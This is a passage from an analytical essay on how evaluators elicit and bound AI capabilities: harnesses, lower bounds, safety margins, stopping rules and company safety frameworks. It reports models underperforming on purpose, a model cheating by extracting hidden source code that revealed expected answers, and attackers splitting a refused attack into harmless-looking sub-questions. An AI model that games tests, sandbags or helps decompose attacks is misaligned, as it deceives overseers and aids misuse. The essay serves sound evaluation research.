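A calculator is harder to classify, because it can do part of the task. If the task is to add large numbers, the calculator does nearly all the adding. *From Grind to Grasp* would call this assistance, meaning help that reduces the work a system needs to do for a given target. But if the task is to work out the total cost of a loan from a long contract, the model still has to find the right numbers and choose the right operations. A weak model with the same calculator would probably fail. The swap test therefore has to use the task in the capability claim. Harding and Sharadin's definition does not separate these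 cases, because a model that reliably adds with a calculator succeeds under some set of background conditions.

When a model uses a stronger model as a tool, the weaker model may do little except pass on messages. Thangarajah and colleagues ran half of the swap test by replacing Qwen3-Coder-30B's plans with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised Qwen's score by nearly ten points. The other half would keep Claude's plans and replace Qwen with a weaker model.

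An attacker with access to the stronger model may still need the weaker one if the stronger model refuses to plan a whole attack but answers harmless-looking questions about parts of it. A weaker model without such restrictions could split the attack into those questions and combine the answers. Testing either model alone would not reveal this danger, so only a figure for the combined system would describe it. This case favours the system reading more than the other four do.

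A model that copies an answer from its harness produces the right output without the ability that the output seems to show. The philosophy of dispositions has a similar case, in which a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile. Checking the model's answer doesn't reveal the copying, because the copied answer is correct. The tester has to change the question, as ARC Prize did when it moved Claude Opus 4.6 and its hand-crafted harness from a known game to an unfamiliar one.

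Many harnesses help in a less obvious way, by containing general strategies for a type of problem. Changing the numbers in a question would not reveal this help, since the strategy would still work. Running weaker models in the same harness is a better check, because they should score close to the stronger model if the strategy accounts for most of its performance.

Fine-tuning on new knowledge, unlike the other four cases, changes the weights, so the argument from fixed weights does not apply to it. For Harding and Sharadin, the result is a new model. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis observes that people can give things dispositions and take them away. Glassblowers, for instance, heat-treat a new joint to make it less fragile, which changes the joint rather than revealing a sturdiness it already had.

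A test can create the property it is supposed to detect. Philosophers imagine a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever something is about to touch it. Anyone who tested the wire by touching it would wrongly conclude it had been live beforehand. A tester makes the same mistake by fine-tuning a model on knowledge it lacks and then attributing the new score to the original model.

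Swapping harnesses cannot reveal this error, so the tester has to vary the training data. If fine-tuning on a few examples of one kind of task also improves performance on others, as it did with the password-locked models, the model probably had the abilities already. If only data containing the missing facts improve the score, the training probably supplied those facts. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing needed for fine-tuning could measure how hard an ability is to bring out, and that if very little is needed, the original model probably had the ability. This is weaker evidence for factual knowledge, because teaching a model one secret fact may also take very little computing.

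Balasubramanian and colleagues used a method to improve a model without training it. They compared the internal activity of a base model with that of its post-trained version and treated the difference as a direction. They then translated this direction into another model's internal coordinates and added it to that model's activity as it ran. A direction from 4-billion-parameter models raised a 14-billion-parameter base model's score on a mathematics test from 61.1% to 71.3%. The larger model's own post-trained version scored 67.8%.

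The larger model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from a direction computed from a small set of prompts without answers, so the gain is good evidence that most of the ability was already in its weights. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues chose the strength of the adjustment and several other settings by testing them on separate questions, which may account for some of the improvement.

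Whether an ability was hidden or newly taught matters for describing the original model, but often matters less for safety. If an attacker could cheaply teach an openly released model to do something dangerous, the release creates that risk even if the original model completely lacked the ability.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

People sometimes support the system reading with a claim about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their best example is phishing. A phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harm lies in the web page or attachment it leads to. An attacker doesn't have to show that page or attachment to the model, so the model could avoid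 writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as software that scans emails and blocks dangerous links. Their exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They think the argument applies less strongly to many failures other than misuse, such as accidents and bias.

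Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *Jural Networks* in May 2024 that AI safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that changing the model itself is sometimes a sensible way to make AI safer. Other measures belong in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and choosing between changes to the model and these other measures takes judgement. He therefore rejects blanket statements that rule out either kind. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that work on models can be useful, so the two sides differ less than their titles suggest.

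Neither position settles whether capability belongs to the model or the whole system. The phishing argument assumes that models can write persuasive emails, which Narayanan and Kapoor had confirmed in small tests, but the model lacks information about the email's purpose. Someone who attributes the ability to write the email entirely to the model can therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about safety.

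O'Keefe's claim is about where to intervene, and people can change a relation by changing either side of it. An astronaut can reduce her weight by dieting, but her weight also depends on gravity, so she can reduce it by going to the Moon too. Similarly, retraining a model can make a system less dangerous even if capability is a relation between the model and its conditions.

The essay does support testing strong systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to build better attack software around models, so that defenders learn early what attackers will soon be able to do. They also want outsiders to lead this work. A company has a reason not to build the most effective attack system it can, because it might discover a danger it can't remove from the model.

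### Four uses of one number

People can judge a capability figure by what it helps them predict, even if nobody settles what a capability ultimately is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) takes this approach. A nomological network is the set of regular connections between a concept and the things researchers can observe, such as scores on other tests. The paper finds it unclear what possessing reasoning as an inner attribute would mean for a model, and argues that talk of capabilities is useful because it helps people describe, predict and evaluate behaviour. By this standard, different figures suit different purposes.

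| Figure | Ranking models | Forecasting | Safety decision | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under a fixed harness | Reliable for that harness | Useful if the harness still suits new models | Covers only that system | Harness version, tools, settings, token budget, attempts, reruns |
| Lower bound | Unsuitable | Weak | Can show that a model is above a threshold | Conditions of the best result, everything else the testers tried, help from the harness |
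| Best score within a stated cost | Good at that cost | Good if measured at several costs | The most useful of the four | What the cost includes, date of the prices, enhancements tried |
| Position on a scale from many benchmarks | Good for broad comparisons | The most useful of the four | Early warning only | Benchmarks, harness for each score, margin of error |

A score under a fixed harness has a clear meaning, and anyone with the same software can check it. It supports a general ranking of models only if their order stays roughly the same in other harnesses, and how far it does varies a great deal between benchmarks. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can be unfair because they can hold back one model more than another. They would compare models by testing each under the conditions where it does best. That approach favours whichever model has received the most effort,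 so testers who use it should report how long they spent looking for good conditions for each one.

A lower bound means only that some system containing the model can do at least this well. One strong result can therefore show that a model has crossed a threshold, provided that reruns confirm the result and the harness did not supply the answer. But lower bounds cannot be used to rank models. If one model can solve at least 40% of the tasks and another at least 60%, the first may be the better model if its testers stopped looking for ways to raise its score too early.

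To find the best score within a stated cost, testers have to search across harnesses. In the notation used earlier, where B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H,

best score of M at cost c = the highest B(M, H) among harnesses H that cost no more than c

H includes the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts. If testers allow fine-tuning, they should say so and report the resulting model as a separate one. Nobody can try every harness, so the measured figure is a lower bound on the true maximum.

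The cost limit also prevents most of the absurd results in the earlier cases. A calculator adds almost nothing to the cost, so there is little reason to exclude it. Calls to a stronger model count towards the total. If a harness contains the answer, the cost of finding it should count too, and that may be more than the attacker could afford.

Which model ranks higher can depend on the spending limit per task. Suppose model A solves 50% of tasks at $1 each and 55% at $100, while model B solves 30% at $1 and 70% at $100. Model A is the better choice for a company with millions of small requests, but model B is the greater concern if an attacker can spend $100 on each attempt. Testers can show this only by reporting each model's scores at more than one cost. They also need to say whether the cost includes engineering work on the harness as well as computing. Someone who downloads a finished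 harness avoids that work, which might otherwise take months.

Scales built from many benchmarks serve a different purpose. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, is one example. A common way to build such a scale is to assume that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's position on the scale, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how quickly scores rise as C increases. Researchers fit C, D and a to all the scores together, so they can compare two models that have never been run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. If a is 0.1, a model whose position equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model ten points higher scores about 73%.

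A harness can also distort the scale. If a better harness raises a model's score on this benchmark from 50% to 73%, the model seems to gain ten points on the scale, although its weights are the same. Averaging with nine equally weighted benchmarks whose scores do not change reduces that gain to about one point. Averaging does not reduce the distortion if the same harness lowers the model's scores on every benchmark, or if developers report results from their own harnesses for new models while older models' scores come from a simpler one. In the second case, part of the apparent progress would be progress in harnesses.

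Such a scale is most useful for forecasting, because it can cover many years of models even as old benchmarks reach their ceilings and new ones replace them. Researchers can test it by leaving out one benchmark, fitting the scale to the rest and seeing how well it predicts the missing scores. An overall position is too general for a safety decision, because two models at the same point can differ greatly in their ability to attack computer networks. Training a model heavily on that skill might barely move it on an index made up mostly of mathematics and general knowledge. A sharp rise in a new model's position is a good reason to test it for dangerous abilities sooner, but a modest position doesn't justify skipping those tests.

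## When a finding that a model is below a danger threshold holds

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to succeed once. If it fails, a method they didn't try might still work, so a finding that the model is below a danger threshold depends on how good their methods were.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from hacking in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data than its reserved space can hold. With a new harness called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them with one attempt each and 100% with several. A tester who took 5% as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated it.

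A success is strong evidence only if it is genuine. METR (2026) detected more cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust.

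How much testers' failure to elicit harmful answers proves depends on the claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out the statistics for tests that count such answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. That result is useful to a company that wants to limit a common problem. It gives little assurance against an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts, because a rate of 0.57% would still produce about six successes. If the claim is that no method could ever bring out a dangerous ability, a test with no harmful answers provides almost no support for it, however many prompts the testers use.

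Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure when harm is common. With 520 prompts, a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1. But exactly one harmful answer also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate would give about five on average. The comparison is therefore about how often a model does something, and one genuine success is still enough to show that it can.

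Testers can make a failure more informative by first trying their methods on a positive control, a model they know has the ability. If they think there is a 50% chance that a new model has the ability, and their methods detect it in 90% of models that have it and give a false alarm for 10% of those that don't, a failure lowers the chance to 10%. If the methods detect it in only 30% of models that have it, with the same false alarm rate, a failure lowers the chance to about 44%. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how well their methods do on them.

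### What a negative finding has to specify

Testers need to state which actors a finding covers, what resources and access those actors have, and how long the finding lasts, because no test can support the claim that a model cannot help with a serious cyberattack under any circumstances. A test can support the claim, for example, that a small criminal group with $10,000 of computing, using the model through its public service, could not get it to score above 50% on a given set of tasks before March.

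AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. These differences affect who should do the testing. A chemist with no programming experience may be unable to build a good harness, while a programmer may be unable to tell whether the model's chemistry is right. A test run by only one of them would be weak evidence of what a group that includes both could do with the model.

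METR came close to this kind of statement in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found that further development at OpenAI was unlikely, in the following six months, to produce AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or AI that can acquire and defend the resources to run without human help. This finding depends on there being no major break in the trend. METR did not assess misuse, biological weapons or persuasion, so the finding does not rule out those risks.

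### People and models as adversaries

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a person could achieve with a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a harness around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most harm the model itself might do in deployment if real use brings out behaviour that testing did not.

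In both cases, testers replace the adversary with a substitute that is at least as dangerous. A red team, a group of people who try to make the model do harm, can stand in for malicious users. To simulate an untrustworthy model, testers can instruct or train a version of the same model to do as much damage as it can, for example by hiding security flaws in a company's code.

Testers can judge a substitute for a human attacker more easily than a substitute for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because they can compare the substitute's skill and resources with the attacker's. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers concerned about misuse only need to find the abilities that people could bring out. A model that acts against its developer's wishes might also use abilities that no tester discovered.

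### The argument from matching the adversary

For human attackers, a negative finding rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The testers have at least as much skill, money, tools and access to the model as the attackers.
2. The testers try seriously, on tasks that represent the real danger, and the model stays below the threshold.
3. The model and the conditions of its use stay the same until the next test.
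4. Therefore, the attackers will not get the model above the threshold before the next test.

Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The team would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model, and each member would probably be more skilled. Open-source AI developers as a whole are more capable than this red team, but the team can use whatever they publish, just as a terrorist could.

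Testers can make up for a shortage of people or time with better access to the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends testing versions of a model in which safeguards do not suppress its abilities. Testers who can fine-tune the model have a large advantage over attackers who can only send prompts to a public service.

A government is harder to match. Barnett and Thiergart note that states have specialised expertise and large resources, and that information about what they can do is classified. They suggest that states may have little reason to put much effort into a model that doesn't significantly exceed human abilities, because acting directly would be easier. This is less reassuring if the model can automate attacks at scale, even if it is less skilled than a person.

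Even poorly funded attackers may do more than write prompts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that an adversary with eight hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, could improve an agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting point, without outside help. Testers who match an attacker's small budget therefore have to consider how the attacker could use it to improve the agent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this kind of matching an audit criterion and gives one provider 50% on it because the provider lists elicitation methods without linking them to what attackers might do.

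Publishing the weights makes the third premise false, because the developer can no longer control how people modify the model or withdraw it if a later test shows it is dangerous. A red team would have to match the improvements anyone might make to the model in the future, which Redwood Research thinks is probably impossible.

Theft of the weights has the same effect for whoever gets them, and it also makes the first premise false if the testers were relying on better access. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that experts believed determined states could already steal the weights of frontier models. A developer that relies on its testers' better access therefore also has to show that it can keep the weights secure.

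Better harnesses can make the third premise false even when the weights are safe. Newer AI models can too, because a model might use models released after its test as tools, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can repeat the test with the new harnesses and tools and restrict access if the score is too high.

### How METR looks for abilities a test has missed

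METR's (2024) example protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities gives the most practical account of how hard testers should try. Testers first improve the prompts and the harness and fine-tune the model on a set of development tasks. They then run the resulting system on separate test tasks, so that the final score does not depend on solutions tailored to the test. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's Barnes explains that testers should remove all spurious failures on the development tasks before they move to the test tasks. Spurious failures, such as a crash in the harness, do not reflect a real limit of the model.

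Someone also has to read the records of unsuccessful test runs to find out why they failed. The pattern of results is another check. For example, METR would assume that a model's overall score is misleading if the model failed 30% of the tasks that take people several minutes but completed 20% of the tasks that take them about a month.

Each task needs a token budget that costs at least twice as much as paying a person to do the work. If a task takes eight hours of labour at $100 an hour, the model gets at least $1,600 of computing. METR set this minimum partly because agents in 2024 rarely made good use of much more. AISI's results from 2026 show that newer models make good use of larger budgets on hacking tasks, so twice the labour cost may now be too little for some threats.

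By METR's basic criterion, elicitation is sufficient if another team could not quickly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. METR designed its protocol so that a small team could complete it in about a month for less than $2 million. If a developer's team can't elicit much greater abilities in that time, METR regards this as moderately good evidence that nobody else could without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and general progress with agents may later make such an improvement easy.

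These guidelines can also produce a score that is too high. METR warns that testers may treat a real failure as spurious and give the model credit for something it can't do. They may also miss an easily fixed weakness, such as generally poor reasoning, that does not show up as a specific failure.

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked the effects of task selection, scoring, harness and token budget, and none changed its conclusion. Its main estimate of the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. Leaving out seven tasks that appeared faulty raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. OpenAI's Codex harness seemed to do significantly worse than METR's, although the two ran on somewhat different tasks. METR gave each attempt up to 32 million tokens and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

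The conclusion also relied on two statements from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify. OpenAI told METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model, and that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

### How much margin to leave

Even excellent elicitation measures only what people can do with a model at the time of the test. METR recommends a safety margin because the developer may improve the model before the next evaluation, and so may malicious or reckless outsiders, especially if they steal the weights.

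Suppose a policy sets a danger threshold at 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and the best score that testers can get is 35%. They expect new enhancements to add up to 10 percentage points before the next test:

adjusted score = best measured score + allowance = 35 + 10 = 45

The adjusted score is below 50, so the finding that the model is below the threshold holds. With the same measured score but an allowance of 20 points, the adjusted score would be 55 and the finding would fail. The finding holds for any allowance below 15 points.

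The size of the allowance depends on how long the finding has to last. If enhancements add 10 points every six months at a steady rate, a model 15 points below the threshold will reach it after nine months. A company can rely on the finding if it retests after six months, but not if it waits a year, because it would then need an allowance of 20 points.

Chance variation also uses up some of the margin. If the 35% comes from 200 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 6.6 points. The true score could then be as high as 41.6%, and adding 10 points brings it to 51.6%, which is over the threshold. With 800 tasks, the margin of error is about 3.3 points, so the upper estimate is 48.3% after adding the 10 points, and the finding holds. Under METR's protocol, testers whose 95% interval includes the threshold should either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold.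 If they rerun the tasks, they also have to correct for stopping once they get a favourable result.

Choosing the allowance is the weakest part of the calculation. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points and METR's own work added about 8, which might have been due to chance. An allowance of 10 points would therefore have been far too small for the base model and perhaps adequate for the post-trained one. That comparison comes from only one old model and one set of tasks. Project Naptime's gain of 66 points on a single type of flaw would have exceeded almost any allowance.

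For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead combined a range of estimates for the model's current time horizon with a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI might have been using similarly capable models internally for some time before the release. A pessimistic projection, at the 97.5th percentile, gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too short for either danger.

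METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol is only an ambiguous check on this projection. When METR counted all cheating as failure, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours, below the ceiling METR had projected for April. When it left out the attempts with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR still concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement may be reasonable, but it relies less on METR's own measurements than the finding about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did.

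### When testers can stop

Testers have to stop at some point, and the rule they use affects what their result means.

| Rule | When the testers stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau on development tasks | Further work no longer raises the score | The team may have run out of good ideas |
| Fixed budget | The planned time or money runs out | The score may still be rising |
| Adversary's budget | The testers have spent as much as the attackers could, with equal or better skill and access | Attackers' resources are hard to estimate |
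| Retest when methods change | The testers stop for now and start again after a relevant advance | Attackers can use the advance before the retest |

A plateau in scores is useful evidence if the team tried varied methods, including fine-tuning. It is weak evidence if the team only reworded prompts, because GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score might have looked like a plateau too. Testers should also check that improvements on the development tasks carry over to the test tasks, since the harness may suit only the tasks used to develop it.

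A company can commit to a fixed budget in advance, and an auditor can easily check that it spent the money. But the budget need not reflect the danger, since two million dollars may be far more than a lone criminal could spend and far less than a government could.

Matching the adversary's budget is the best rule for deciding whether a finding holds, because it supplies the first premise of the argument. The budget estimate can be rough if it errs on the high side. Testers who reach the estimated budget while the score is still rising quickly should continue if they can, since attackers may have more resources than expected.

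Retesting limits how long a mistaken finding can last. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each AI company periodically instead of focusing on a single model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such exercises in 2026, the first in February and March and the second from August to October. The safety margin still has to cover at least the time between the publication of a better harness and the end of the next test.

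Evaluators still need to try other elicitation methods after setting one option to its maximum. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This prevents a low effort setting from hiding an ability, but a different harness could still raise the score, as one did for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

*model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that weak elicitation or easier tests are acceptable if the developer is doing the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a model that scores 3% after a day of elicitation probably does not need another month of it, but a model that scores 35% does.

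### When the score keeps rising

If the score is still rising when testers run out of budget, they may still be able to support a narrower finding. Suppose the model scores 35% with $100 of computing per task, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 4 points. At $1,000 it would score 39%, or 49% with the 10-point allowance for new enhancements. At $10,000 it would score 43%, or 53% with the allowance. The testers could report that the model is below the threshold for attackers who spend up to $1,000 per task, but not for those who spend $10,000.

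This calculation assumes that the curve keeps the same slope, which becomes less certain the further the testers extend it. The calculation also covers only extra spending on the same method. If small changes to the harness are still producing large gains, the testers have no stable curve to extend and little basis for any negative finding.

In that case, the cautious response is to treat the model as above the threshold until there is better evidence. METR's protocol suggests that a developer whose model reaches a level of concern should often pause and build more thorough tests before taking expensive measures against a risk that may not exist. METR also warns that a developer under pressure to release a model could design the new tests to give the result it wants, so independent experts should examine them.

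### Models that underperform on purpose

The methods described so far assume that the model is trying to do well. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behavioural tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's ability without this assumption, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability.

Fine-tuning is the main remedy for a model that underperforms on evaluations. If the model also underperforms on the training tasks, and the training rewards better answers, fine-tuning will probably remove the behaviour. Experiments with password-locked models support this, although researchers had created the underperformance themselves. Fine-tuning is less reliable for abilities beyond those of people, because people may be unable to demonstrate or recognise a good answer.

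Testers can also look for signs that a model is holding back, such as a score far below the trend for similar models, or failures on easy tasks alongside successes on hard ones. The Redwood Research author did not think that models at the time of writing could underperform selectively. That assumption is now less safe. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning, but it described its evidence as weak.

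Deliberate underperformance weakens findings about the model's own behaviour more than findings about human attackers. If a model hides an ability from testers who can fine-tune it, attackers with less access may not be able to bring it out either, unless the model chooses to help them. But a model acting by itself in deployment could use the ability whenever it had a reason to.

### Whether someone could always try harder

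The strictest critics doubt that a negative finding can ever be justified. *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* questions whether tests could ever prove that a system lacks an ability, whatever elicitation techniques people use. Barnett and Thiergart say that current methods, which judge a model by its observed behaviour, cannot establish an upper limit on its abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

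The objection is correct about unlimited elicitation, but a finding about misuse does not need to cover that. With enough additional training, someone could turn almost any large model into a dangerous one. If that would cost as much as building the ability from another model or hiring experts to do the work, the original model gives the attacker little help. Testers therefore need to cover only the amount of effort an attacker could spend while this model was still worth using. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess misuse this way if they consistently did better than attackers, but argued in 2024 that real evaluations fell far short.

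*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests treating every result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative safety margin. This works against gradual improvement, but to cover a sudden jump like Project Naptime's, the margin would have to be so wide that only very weak models would pass. Frequent retesting protects better against such jumps if the developer can still withdraw the model.

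The objection is much stronger when the weights are public, because the finding would have to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Even then, a model can be so weak that no realistic effort would make it dangerous, just as Lifland and colleagues thought no realistic effort would make GPT-2 good at competitive programming. If a model is close to the threshold, its developer cannot honestly claim, before publishing the weights, that it will always stay below.

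The reply about cost does not apply to a capable model that might act against its developer. Such a model could look for better ways to use its own abilities, so testers would have no outside attacker whose skill and budget they could match. They would need other evidence, such as proof that monitoring and access controls would stop the model even if it were more capable than it appeared in testing.

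## What company frameworks and EU rules ask of elicitation

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how hard to test a model, under safety policies that they write and can change. METR's comparison of these policies lists twelve developers that have published one. In the European Union, a law and an accompanying code of practice add requirements.

Three of the policies cover most of the frontier models discussed so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) dates from April. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls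 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is judged | "AI systems" in the thresholds, models in the reports | Models and agent systems | Models, with all versions from one training run counted together |
| Tools and fine-tuning | No set method | Best available harness and a version that rarely refuses; fine-tuning if the weights will be released | Harness and other additions, in the 2025 version |
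| Attackers to match | From people with basic technical training to a well-funded expert team | The adversary in each threat model | Low- to medium-resourced actors, for weapons |
| Margin | No number | No number, but each result is a lower bound | An alert threshold just below each critical level |
| Retest | A report every three to six months, sooner for much more capable models | New models and significant changes in deployment | Scheduled assessments |

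### What the companies judge

All three companies' frameworks refer to both the model and the system. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe "AI systems", but the more serious one depends on what a team could do "using the model". OpenAI's framework covers agent systems as well as models. It also requires a new assessment if OpenAI changes how people can use an existing model, for example by letting customers fine-tune it. This is close to the relational reading, since the judgement may change while the weights stay the same.

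Google counts different versions as one model if their base capabilities come from the same foundational training run. The GPT-4 versions that METR tested would presumably count as one model, although the base model completed 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version completed 30%. The rule is harmless if Google tests each important version, but if Google relied on an early version's result for later ones, it would miss most of what post-training adds.

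Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research does not depend on any single model. Anthropic reaches it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate for reasons plausibly due to automation. Anthropic measures progress partly in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. At double that rate, two years of progress would fit into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

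In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two judgements are compatible, but no amount of elicitation on Mythos 5.2 could have settled whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

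### Tools, attackers and margins

OpenAI gives the most specific instructions on elicitation. Its evaluations should approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. Testers use the highest-capability settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. They add fine-tuning only if attackers will be able to fine-tune, as when OpenAI plans to release the weights. This saves effort, but the tests could miss what someone could do by stealing and fine-tuning weights that OpenAI meant to keep private. Fine-tuning was also the only method that recovered the hidden programming ability of circuit-broken models, so it can help testers even when attackers can't fine-tune.

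AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which the framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. OpenAI often runs "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, and less often runs more rigorous "Deep Dives". This division works only if the Scalable Evaluations use a reasonably good harness. Suppose a score of 30% on a Scalable Evaluation triggers a Deep Dive. A model that scores 20% in a weak harness but would score 45% in a better one would never get the Deep Dive.

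Anthropic's current policy has no comparable instructions. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it relies on written arguments about risk instead. This lets testers adopt new methods quickly, but it also means outsiders cannot show that testers failed to use a required method.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google promised that testers would try to give models suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that the results would also apply to systems people were likely to build. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which applies the framework to a new model, has sections on elicitation and independent external testing. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it also covers deliberate underperformance.

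The companies set their thresholds with different attackers in mind. Google's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns actors with low to medium resources. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known types of weapon and people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's example of a relevant attacker is a programme with millions of dollars and help from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace a specialist whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred in the world. A test in which students question a chatbot would be almost irrelevant to this threshold, because the students would have less skill and weaker tools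 than the team.

The measured help from the same model also depends on the baseline. Google compares against a world without generative AI, while Anthropic's example of a baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best models of 2023. If a team has a 2% chance of success without generative AI, 4% with a 2023 model and 7% with a new model, the new model adds five percentage points against Google's baseline and three against Anthropic's example.

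None of the three policies sets a numerical margin that outsiders could check. Google comes closest with its alert threshold, which is slightly below each critical level. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. The protection this gives depends on how far below the critical level Google sets the threshold and how long it waits between assessments.

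### What Anthropic removed from its retesting rules

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer of effective compute between the tested model and a dangerous one. They had to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. If the 1% refers to training compute, testers of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have had 10²³ for elicitation, about a third of what it took to train GPT-3. That would have been enough for most of the fine-tuning techniques in the 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues.

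The sixfold buffer could shrink to a factor of 1.5 before the next test, because a model that had just passed could grow fourfold in the meantime (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5). Any enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain above 1.5 on a dangerous task could then use up the rest. The three-month limit existed partly to catch such gains.

Anthropic did not fully follow these rules in their first year. It acknowledges on its policy page that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer because it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. It also finished one round three days late because the testers were still improving their elicitation. It judged that none of these shortfalls created more than minimal risk.

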